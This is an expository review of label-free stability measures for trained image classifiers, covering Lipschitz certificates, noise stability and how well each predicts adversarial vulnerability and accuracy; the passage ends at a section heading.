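# Label-free stability measures for trained classifiers and whether they predict adversarial vulnerability

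## What can be measured about a classifier without labels

A label-free stability measure is a number that shows how far a trained classifier's output moves when its input changes slightly. Computing one requires the classifier and a supply of inputs, but not labels, the correct classes of those inputs, which people often have to add by hand. Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate image classifiers can fail under changes too small for a person to notice, and the usual tests for this weakness require labelled data and a good deal of computing. If a label-free measure that takes little computing predicted the weakness, an operator could check a model on the unlabelled data it receives in use. The same measure might also predict accuracy on new data, on the reasoning that a classifier whose output changes sharply between neighbouring inputs has probably memorised its training examples.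 Experiments are needed to find out whether any measure predicts either one, but a fair part of the answer follows from the definitions.

### Classifiers, perturbations and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction matches the label y.

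A perturbation is a change added to x. Its l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates, and its l∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values per image, and allows an l∞ size of 8/255, so every value may shift by up to 8 steps on its scale of 255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 size of about 1.74. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of x, measured by either size.

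An adversarial example is a misclassified point in that ball found by deliberate search, called an attack. One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, takes the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which gives x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

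A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, as a fraction of the image's norm. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average estimate was 0.12 with the fast gradient sign method and 0.023 with the paper's own search. The cruder attack therefore made the network look about five times as robust as the better search showed it to be.

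Later attacks are better, and their results agree more closely. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) used one attack to estimate how far each of 10,000 test images lay from the nearest change of class. It then compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from that change with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same perturbation size. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models. This agreement is reassuring, though both searches can miss the same adversarial examples.

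### Robust means correct and stable

In the course of a study of network width, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, wrote down an identity that governs everything a label-free measure can say about attacks. An input is robust if the classifier assigns the correct class to every point in its ε-ball. The input itself is one of those points. So robustness amounts to two conditions: the classifier gets the input right, and it gives every other point in the ball the same class as the input. In symbols,

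S_robust = S_correct ∩ S_stable.

Accuracy is the share of inputs in S_correct, and robust accuracy is the share in S_robust. Wu and colleagues found no existing name for the share in S_stable, so they called it perturbation stability. It can be measured without labels because only correctness depends on them.

Write A for accuracy, S for perturbation stability and R for robust accuracy. Elementary set arithmetic then gives

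A + S − 1 ≤ R ≤ the smaller of A and S,

with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. Take a classifier with accuracy 85% and perturbation stability 60%. If all of its errors fall on stable inputs, the 15% of errors use up a quarter of the stable set and robust accuracy is 45%. If all of its errors fall on unstable inputs, every stable input is also correct and robust accuracy is 60%. Without further information any value between the two is possible. The width of the range is 100% minus the larger of A and S, here 15 points, so for a classifier with 99% accuracy a measurement of stability fixes robust accuracy to within a point.

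Someone without labels knows S but not A, and can state only the ceiling, that robust accuracy is at most 60%. Because attacks miss some adversarial examples, an S estimated by attack can be too high but not too low. The ceiling is then still valid, though it may be looser than necessary, but the floor A + S − 1 may be wrong. Certificates are proofs that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction. The share of inputs with a certificate can be lower than the true S but not higher, so it gives a valid floor but no ceiling.

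A classifier that returns the same class for every input illustrates the absence of a floor. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it has 10% accuracy, 100% perturbation stability and 10% robust accuracy, and the bounds meet at that last value. Wu and colleagues observed a milder form of this during training, when stability declined as the network learnt to tell classes apart. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021), a paper on decision trees, uses the constant classifier to explain why its field defines stability and robustness separately and treats robustness as the goal. Any label-free measure of output change, however refined, gives the constant classifier a perfect score.

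One advantage of stability over robustness is that it is defined even at unlabelled points. Calzavara and colleagues argue that a test input is only one of many neighbouring inputs that could have been drawn, so a robustness score may depend on which one was. They therefore define a classifier as resilient on a test input if it is robust there and stable on all the neighbours, whose correct classes are unknown. In their illustration, a decision tree's robustness is 0.4 on one test set and much higher on another that is almost identical, while its resilience is 0.4 on both.

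### Six families of measure

Six kinds of quantity recur in research on label-free measures. In the table below, f is the classifier's output, p is its vector of probabilities, and x′ is a perturbed copy of the input x.

| Measure | Formula | Access and cost per input | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | √(Σᵢⱼ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²) | Gradients; about one backward pass per class | Average-case, for very small perturbations |
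| Local Lipschitz constant | Largest ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ in the ball | Gradients; a search with many passes | Worst-case |
| Noise stability | Probability that x + noise keeps the class of x | Predicted classes only; thousands of forward passes | Average-case |
| Output divergence | D(f(x), f(x′)) | Outputs if x′ is random; gradients too if x′ comes from a search | Either, depending on x′ |
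| Logit margin | Highest logit minus second-highest | Logits; one forward pass | No perturbation; a stand-in for a worst-case distance |
| Perturbation stability | Share of inputs for which no x′ in the ball changes the class | Usually gradients; ten or more forward and backward passes per attack | Worst-case |

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities and averaged its norm over test inputs, noting that this requires no labels. They interpreted the squared norm as the average squared change in the output under small random noise, divided by the noise variance. If independent Gaussian noise of tiny variance v is added to every input coordinate, the output changes by approximately the Jacobian times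 the noise. The expected square of this change is v times the squared norm, because the cross terms vanish when the noise in different coordinates is independent. They used probabilities rather than logits because the same norm computed on the logits predicted test performance less well. They also tried another label-free measure, suited to piecewise linear networks, which counts how many boundaries between linear regions an image crosses as it is shifted sideways.

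A local Lipschitz constant uses a maximum instead of an average. For a function with one smooth output, it is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. The norm has to match the perturbation. For l2 perturbations it is the ordinary length of the gradient, and for l∞ perturbations it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers either search for the maximum with PGD, which can only underestimate the constant, or extrapolate from gradients at random points, as in the CLEVER score.

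If the ratio is at most L, the output moves by no more than εL across the whole ball. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, note that the converse fails, because an output can stay within a narrow band and still be extremely steep over a very short stretch. A large constant is therefore weak evidence of vulnerability. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) objects that a worst-case quantity describes typical changes over a dataset poorly, and replaces it with an average-case one. That quantity is also called "perturbation stability", but it differs from the one Wu and colleagues defined, and its scale is reversed, with smaller values for more stable networks.

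Noise stability measures how a classifier responds to random perturbations larger than those the Jacobian norm considers. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define it as the probability that the predicted class stays the same when Gaussian noise is added to the input. They motivate it with two hypothetical points, each surrounded by a ball of small perturbations. The classifier is correct on 99% of the ball around the first point and 1% of the ball around the second. A worst-case test treats the points alike because both have adversarial examples nearby, even though almost any random change to the second causes an error. If the noise always stays within the ball, the worst-case test only checks whether the probability is below one.

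The simplest way to estimate noise stability is to classify many noisy copies of an input and count how many keep its predicted class. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, and Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 per input on small image networks before the estimate settled. They therefore derived formulas that replace the network with a linear approximation near the input. These formulas are exact for a linear classifier and become less accurate the more nonlinear the network is within the range of the noise.

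Sampling of this kind cannot replace an attack. Casadio and colleagues distinguish three questions about a stability property: whether it holds everywhere in the ball, which a proof answers; whether an attacker can find a violation, which an attack answers; and how often an ordinary user would meet one, which random sampling answers. When they drew random points from the ball, the property that the output stays within a fixed distance held 100% of the time. On an ordinarily trained network for pictures of clothing, a program that searches for proofs proved the same property for only 0.5% of the images.

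Stability can also be measured under benign changes other than random noise. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild operations to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. They record the share of operations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and the average change in the top probability. The second measure misses predictions that flip to another class at the same confidence. On standard image networks, the procedure took 8 to 15 times as much computation as a plain prediction. They distinguish consistency, which is a model's agreement with itself, from accuracy, which is its agreement with the label, and this distinction applies to the whole family of label-free stability measures.

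Output divergence compares a classifier's full output on a clean input with its full output on a perturbed copy, so it can detect changes that leave the predicted class the same. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) adds it to the training loss, giving L₀ + α·D(f(x), f(x′)), where L₀ is the ordinary loss, x′ is a distorted copy of x, and α sets the weight of stability. Only L₀ uses labels, and a constant output would reduce the divergence to zero. The divergence is an average-case measure when x′ is random and a worst-case measure when x′ is found by search. The search has to start slightly away from the clean input, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

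The logit margin takes by far the least compute of the six measures, since it needs only a single forward pass. It stands in for the input margin, the distance from the input to the nearest point in another class, which nobody can compute exactly for deep networks in general. Ngnawé and colleagues explain that, because a network's last layer is linear, the distance to the nearest boundary in the space of features that feed it equals the gap between two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If all those lengths are equal, the logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space. Whether distance in feature space tracks distance in the input depends on the particular network, and training may or may not produce this property.

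Measuring perturbation stability without labels requires an attack on the classifier's own prediction. Existing attacks need only a small change, which is to replace the label with the predicted class. DeepFool needs no change, since it already searches for the smallest perturbation that alters the prediction. On correctly classified inputs, attacking the prediction is the same as attacking the label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) observes. On misclassified inputs, a label-based test records a failure before any perturbation, whereas a prediction-based test may show that the wrong prediction is stable. Casadio and colleagues prefer comparison with the network's own output because a robustness penalty that uses the label also penalizes inaccuracy, and a designer may want to weigh the two separately. Exact measurement is impractical for most models.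 *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single decision tree can be checked exactly in time proportional to its size times the number of features, but that the problem is NP-complete for general ensembles of voting trees, so no known method is fast in every case.

Some popular measures seem label-free but require labels. The norm of the loss gradient, ‖∇ₓL(f(x), y)‖, depends on the label y, as do any Lipschitz constant of the loss and average cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Many "margins" in the literature also need labels, because they subtract the highest rival score from the score of the correct class. These margins are negative on errors, whereas the label-free logit margin starts from the predicted class and is never negative. Replacing the correct class with the predicted class gives a label-free version of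 each measure, which is identical to the original on correctly classified inputs. The two versions may therefore not differ at all on training data, which a modern network often fits perfectly. On new data they differ on a share of inputs equal to the error rate, and finding those inputs requires labels.

### One linear classifier

A classifier with two inputs and two classes illustrates how these quantities are related. Let its score be 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when the score is negative. Suppose the score at some input is 1. If the score is the difference between the two logits, the logit margin at that input is also 1.

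The slope of the score is the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and it is the same everywhere, so the local Lipschitz constant for l2 perturbations is also 5. The nearest boundary point in l2 lies in the direction opposite the weight vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the closed form for the perturbation, which is minus the score times the weights divided by the squared slope, here −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). Its length is 1/5 = 0.2, and it lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For l∞ perturbations, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers both coordinates by the same amount. Lowering each by t lowers the score by 7t, so the distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. In both cases the input margin is the logit margin divided by the slope for the chosen norm, which is 5 for l2 and 7 for l∞.

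Noise stability also has a closed form here. Han and colleagues give it as the normal distribution function evaluated at the score divided by the product of the slope and the noise level. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, that is 1/(5 × 0.1) = 2 standard deviations, so the prediction stays the same 97.7% of the time. An adversary with a budget just over 0.2 changes it every time.

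Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten leaves every decision, both distances and the noise stability unchanged. The logit margin rises from 1 to 10, which makes the classifier look ten times as safe, but the slope of the score rises from 5 to 50, which makes it look ten times as vulnerable. The Jacobian norm of the probabilities falls from about 1.39 to about 0.003, which makes the classifier look more than 400 times as safe, because the softmax function is nearly flat when one class has a much larger logit than any other. None of these three measures is very informative alone when comparing classifiers that may differ in scale.

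### Three different tasks

Rescaling the classifier increases every input's logit margin by the same factor, so the inputs keep their order, but the margins change relative to those of other classifiers. A measure can therefore be excellent for ranking one model's inputs and useless for comparing models. The research covers three prediction tasks that are easy to confuse.

To rank models by robustness, a researcher averages the measure over a dataset for each trained network and tests whether networks with better values withstand attacks better. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, judging robustness by a ten-step PGD attack because stronger attacks would have taken too much computation. Its main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy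 on new data. A small gap does not imply high robust accuracy, since a network that is equally vulnerable on both datasets has a gap of zero.

Ranking inputs by vulnerability means taking one fixed network and finding the inputs whose classification an attack of a given size could change. An operator who could do this would know which decisions to send to a person. The ranking is informative only if inputs differ in vulnerability, so Ngnawé and colleagues confine their main study to networks trained to resist attacks. In an ordinary network, the attack can change the classification of nearly every input.

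Predicting test accuracy involves no attacker. Novak and colleagues mostly compared networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, so a difference in test accuracy was also a difference in the generalisation gap.

These tasks depend on stability to different degrees. An input's vulnerability, in the sense that Ngnawé and colleagues use, depends only on stability, so both the target and the measure can be computed without labels. Robust accuracy requires both stability and correctness, and a stability measure can capture at most the first. Ordinary test accuracy is not defined in terms of stability, so if a stability measure predicts it, the reason must lie in how networks happen to learn from their data. That connection can fail, because a constant classifier is perfectly stable whatever its accuracy. To find out how well a measure predicts either kind of accuracy, researchers need labels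 at least once, for the models they use in the test.

The usual score for such comparisons is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs.

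## What a bound on a network's slope proves

For a linear classifier, the logit margin divided by the slope equals the distance to the nearest change of class. A neural network's slope varies from point to point, so the same division may overestimate or underestimate that distance. Dividing by an upper bound that holds everywhere on the slope can't overestimate it. The result is then a certificate that no smaller change to the input will change the predicted class, and computing it requires no label.

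### The certificate

Suppose that a network's vector of logits f has Lipschitz constant L for l2 distances, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every input x and every perturbation δ. Let c be the predicted class, j any other class and M the logit margin. For the prediction to change from c to j, the logit of c must fall by some amount a and the logit of j must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least M. Both amounts are entries in a vector of changes whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

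√2 · L · ‖δ‖ < M.

If the slope is at most L = 10 and the top logit leads the runner-up by M = 3, no perturbation smaller than 3/(1.414 × 10) ≈ 0.212 changes the prediction. The smallest logit change that produces a tie lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5, and its length is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12. With a slope of at most 10, a change of that length requires a perturbation of at least 0.212.

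*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result with the margin measured from the correct class, so its version needs a label and certifies nothing on a misclassified input. But the proof works for whichever class has the highest logit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) both state the theorem for the predicted class.

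Most papers report certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. Measuring it requires labels. *LiST* (2026) notes that the true robust accuracy lies between this share and accuracy under attack. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that assign a class to every pixel, adds a separate "stability" score to describe robustness independently of accuracy.

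The factor √2 comes from measuring distances in the l2 norm. If L is defined using l∞ distances for both inputs and logits, each logit can change by as much as L‖δ‖, so the factor becomes 2 and the certified radius is M/(2L), as Abuduweili and Liu (2024) set out in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. No factor is needed if L bounds the slope of the difference between two logits, which is why the linear example did not have one.

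Dividing the margin by the slope also makes the measure independent of the scale of the logits, because rescaling them multiplies both by the same factor. The margin alone can mislead because, as Brau and colleagues point out, an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an input than a network with a controlled slope, yet a much smaller change to the input can reduce that margin to zero.

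### Why a large constant does not imply vulnerability

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Adding the same steep function to every logit can make L arbitrarily large without changing the differences between logits, and therefore without changing any prediction.

People still often infer from large weights that a network is vulnerable, but no step in that argument is valid in general. Liang and Huang (2020) lay out the steps in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*. Large layer norms supposedly give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. This is taken to imply a large local constant around the inputs, and that in turn to imply that the output changes sharply enough near an input to change the prediction.

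A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of all the norms is an upper bound on the global constant, because ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, never increases the difference between two inputs. The global constant equals this bound only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layers have stretched most. Liang and Huang prove that every layer of a ReLU network can have an arbitrarily large norm while the global constant is zero. For example, a network can multiply its input by 1,000, apply ReLU, multiply by −1,000 and apply ReLU again. Its output is always zero, but the product of its norms is a million.

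A large global constant need not mean a large local one, because the function may be steep only where there are no data. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input x, with one class at x ≤ −1 and the other at x ≥ 1. Its score is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and rises linearly between them in a strip of width 0.001 around zero. The slope in the strip is 2,000, so the global constant certifies the point x = 1 only up to 1/2,000 = 0.0005, although the true distance to the boundary is about 1. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if points of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, there are networks with 100% robust accuracy at size ε and arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

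Even a steep slope right next to the input changes the prediction only if it lowers the top logit relative to another logit and continues far enough to reduce the margin to zero.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of the argument loses in practice. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the steepest gradient that a search found anywhere. That gradient was 1.13 times the steepest near the input. The smallest adversarial perturbation that DeepFool found was 1.82 times the radius implied by the local gradient. These factors multiply to about 82, which roughly matches the gap between the median certified radius, 0.012, and the median perturbation found, 0.97. Imperfect searches may have exaggerated the 39.9 and the 1.82, but most of the slack evidently came from computing the bound rather than from the shape of the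 function.

Bounds are looser for some networks than for others, which can distort a ranking of networks in a way that slack by a constant factor would not. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same kind of network to have a large certified radius, the typical gap between that radius and the perturbation found shrank to a factor of 1.72. Comparing the two networks by their computed bounds would partly reflect how loose each bound is.

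Liang and Huang also tested whether smaller norms help. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and reduced the layer norms with weight decay, with a method that clips the largest singular values, and with two versions of their own penalty. Robust accuracy was practically zero for all the networks at l∞ perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks at 1/255 under AutoAttack. In all 16 combinations of network and method, the strongest setting gave lower robust accuracy than no penalty. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, it fell from 37.0% to between 20.0% and 35.2%, depending on the method. Milder settings sometimes helped, and ResNet-18 reached 43.2% with moderate clipping. Adversarial training produced much more robust networks, with norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

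They suggest that the penalties leave a network less freedom to become flat near the data. Another, simpler reason may be that smaller weights tend to reduce the margin along with the slope, and only the ratio of margin to slope matters. They also attacked a published network whose layers all have an l2 norm of at most 1 and measured 8.4% robust accuracy at an l∞ size of 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best networks of the time. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because a perturbation of that l∞ size can have an l2 size of 1.74, several times the radii for which researchers usually certify such networks.

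### A guarantee for one input at a time

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid the global Lipschitz constant. They reason that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between them, so its global constant describes only the transitions.

As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the gap between the logits of c and j changes by the integral of its slope along the line. The change is therefore at most the length of δ times the steepest gradient of the gap on that line. The direction of δ is not known in advance, so Hein and Andriushchenko use the steepest gradient within a ball of radius R around x. For each rival class they divide the gap at x by that gradient, then keep the smallest result. The argument only covers perturbations inside the ball,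 so the guaranteed radius is this result or R, whichever is smaller. Any R is allowed, so they choose the one that gives the largest guaranteed radius. A larger ball raises the limit set by R but may include steeper gradients.

In the example with the narrow strip, the function is flat on every ball around x = 1 with a radius below 0.9995. The local guarantee is therefore 0.9995, about 2,000 times the global one and close to the true distance. The theorem requires a smooth function, but rounding the corners of the strip makes no practical difference. For a linear classifier, the guarantee is exact. The guarantee is computed from the predicted class, so it needs no label.

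On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the guarantee from the global constant averaged between 13% and 69% of the guarantee from the local constant, depending on the dataset and the training method. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. But a valid local guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the gradient throughout the ball, and deriving one by this method takes rapidly more work as the number of layers grows. Sampling gradients, as the CLEVER score does, gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

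### What certified training has achieved

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found that the coarseness is not inherent in the Lipschitz constant, because a small global constant is compatible with a large certified radius. Let d be the smallest distance between two data points of different classes. They construct a function with Lipschitz constant 2/d that classifies every data point correctly and certifies each one up to a distance of d/2. The function peaks at each point of one class, dips to a trough at each point of the other, and is zero elsewhere. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 in l2 distance from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a certified radius of 2.29. The function memorises its data and would probably do badly on new images, as Huster and colleagues acknowledge.

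Huster and colleagues identified the product of layer norms as the obstacle. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer, which produces x and −x, has an l∞ norm of 1, and the second, which adds them, has an l∞ norm of 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing |x| has a smaller product. They add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the absolute values of its slopes at the two far ends, and show that the total is at most twice the product of the norms. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and each end contributes 1, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. The slope of sin x is also never steeper than 1, but it keeps changing along the whole line, so no ReLU network with a finite product can approximate sin x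 closely everywhere.

Training that penalises the product therefore also penalises useful functions. When Huster and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with this penalty, strengthening it enlarged the certified region at first, but then the region stopped growing and accuracy on clean images fell. Adding layers hardly helped. A bound that treats two layers jointly gives the correct value of 1 for |x|, but it too becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate. Huster and colleagues called for families of networks that can represent any function of a given Lipschitz constant with a tight bound.

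*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all distances, so each matrix has a norm of exactly 1 and the product of the norms doesn't grow with depth. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, so its slope is also bounded by 1. Training must also enlarge the margin, because a network with a fixed slope bound gives certificates close to zero if it is trained without regard to the margin, as Brau and colleagues explain. Tsuzuku and colleagues enlarged it by adding √2 · L times the desired radius to every logit except the correct one during training, so that the correct class had to win by that amount.

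The table gives CIFAR-10 results, all reported by Hu and colleagues. The l2 radii are 36/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14 and 0.42.

| Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at 0.14 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with synthetic training images (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

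The largest network in the table misclassifies 7.3% of the test images, so a count made without labels would find that between 81.7% and 89.0% of the images have a certificate at 0.14. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with two billion parameters had 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified robust accuracy at 0.14. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified robust accuracy. These large improvements refute the prediction that global constants would be useless for deep networks. The radii are still far below the 2.29 that the distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow.

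Such certificates also depend on architecture. Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, multiplies functions of the input by one another, so its slope has no upper limit and an ordinary transformer has no global constant. Researchers have built substitutes with bounded slopes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, works with any architecture, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

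### The first-order estimate and curvature

Using the slope at the input x itself takes much less computation. For each rival class, this method divides the gap between the top logit and the rival's logit by the length of the gap's gradient, then takes the smallest result. If the network were linear, with the slope it has at x, this would be the distance from x to the decision boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko use the same approximation to construct adversarial examples, but they note that for a nonlinear classifier the resulting step may not change the class, so they follow it with a search for the actual boundary.

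Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, determines the error in the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true distance. With two classes, a score of 1 at x and a gradient of length 5, the estimate is 1/5 = 0.2. If the slope becomes steeper by 100 per unit of distance, the score falls by 5t + 50t² over a distance t and reaches zero at t = 0.1, half the estimate. If the slope instead becomes flatter by 20 per unit, the score falls by 5t − 10t², which is never more than 0.625, so there is no boundary in this direction while the curvature lasts.

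A limit on the curvature turns the first-order estimate into a lower and an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. Let m be the score at x, s the length of the gradient there, and k the most by which the gradient can change per unit of distance. A perturbation of length t lowers the score by at most st + kt²/2, and a step of length t directly against the gradient lowers it by at least st − kt²/2. Setting the first expression equal to m gives the lower limit, and setting the second equal to m gives the upper limit. With m = 1, s = 5 and k = 10, the distance lies between 0.17 and 0.28. The upper limit exists only if s² ≥ 2km, because otherwise the curvature could cancel the slope before the score reaches zero. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the edges, so no finite k exists in general. The first-order estimate is then reliable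 only if the boundary lies in the same region as the input or the jumps on the way are small.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use this kind of argument in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* to prove that adversarial examples exist. They consider a two-class convolutional network with random weights and an input, fixed in advance, whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. With a probability of at least 95% over the weights, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the prediction. If most of the input's entries are not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input's is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For 3,072 values, 1/√d is 1.8%, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. The order cannot be smaller in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this order.

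In their proof outline, three conditions hold with high probability: the score is at most a constant a in absolute value, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. A path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient moves the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The bound on the gradient's change improves as the image gets larger.

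"Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights at a standard initialisation, before any training. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU but have not proved it. Training changes the weights, and a network trained for large margins and a small slope can be certified against perturbations of a given size on most of its inputs. The theorem does show that vulnerability need not come from flawed data or overfitting, because these networks have not been trained on any data.

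## Random noise and worst-case perturbations in high dimensions

An attacker needs only one direction in which a small change to the input changes the prediction. Random noise has no preferred direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly parallel to any given decision boundary. A network can therefore keep its prediction under noise many times larger than the perturbation an attacker would need, which limits what an operator can learn from noise stability. Some researchers conclude that noise is a hopeless way to look for adversarial vulnerability, while others use it to estimate the distance to the boundary. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how strong the noise is.

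### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose that an input lies at distance ε from a flat boundary and that someone adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove in their Theorem 1 that the noise carries the input across the boundary with probability at most

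½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For any fixed ratio of δ to ε, this bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. With δ = 10ε in two dimensions, the noise crosses the boundary 44% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the bound is ½ × 0.99^1536, or about one in ten million.

Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the input crosses it. Random noise spreads its length over all n dimensions, so its component in any one direction is typically about 1/√n of the total. For n = 3,072, √n is about 55, so noise of length 10ε typically moves the input about 0.18ε towards the boundary or away from it. The input would have to move about 5.5 times as far to cross a boundary at distance ε. An attacker's perturbation points straight at the boundary, so its whole length moves the input towards it.

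The theorem is about a single input, and leaves open why an accurate classifier should have its boundary so close to the data. Sutton and colleagues describe a simple case in which this happens. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier separates them with the plane halfway between the centres. With ε = 0.05 the balls look almost identical, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies so close to the plane through its centre that hardly any points fall on the wrong side of the classifier's plane. For points spread evenly through the balls, their bounds imply that

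- the classifier is right on at least 98.9% of the points;
- a chosen perturbation of length 0.1 produces an error on at least 98.9% of them;
- a random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.1 leaves at most 4.2% with the wrong class.

The attacker doesn't have to find the right direction by chance, because the gradient of the loss points across the plane at a right angle from every point. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for boundaries that are warped planes, as long as the warping is not too steep.

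Random noise does reveal the weakness if there is no gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, where the boundary runs. A typical point is then only about 1/√n from the boundary, and the noise's component in that direction is of the same order, so the share of points that change class doesn't vanish as the dimension n grows. If the noise has the same radius as the half-balls, that share approaches a quarter. A small gap protects the classifier against noise of a fixed radius but gives it very little protection against an attacker.

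### Attacks and noise on trained networks

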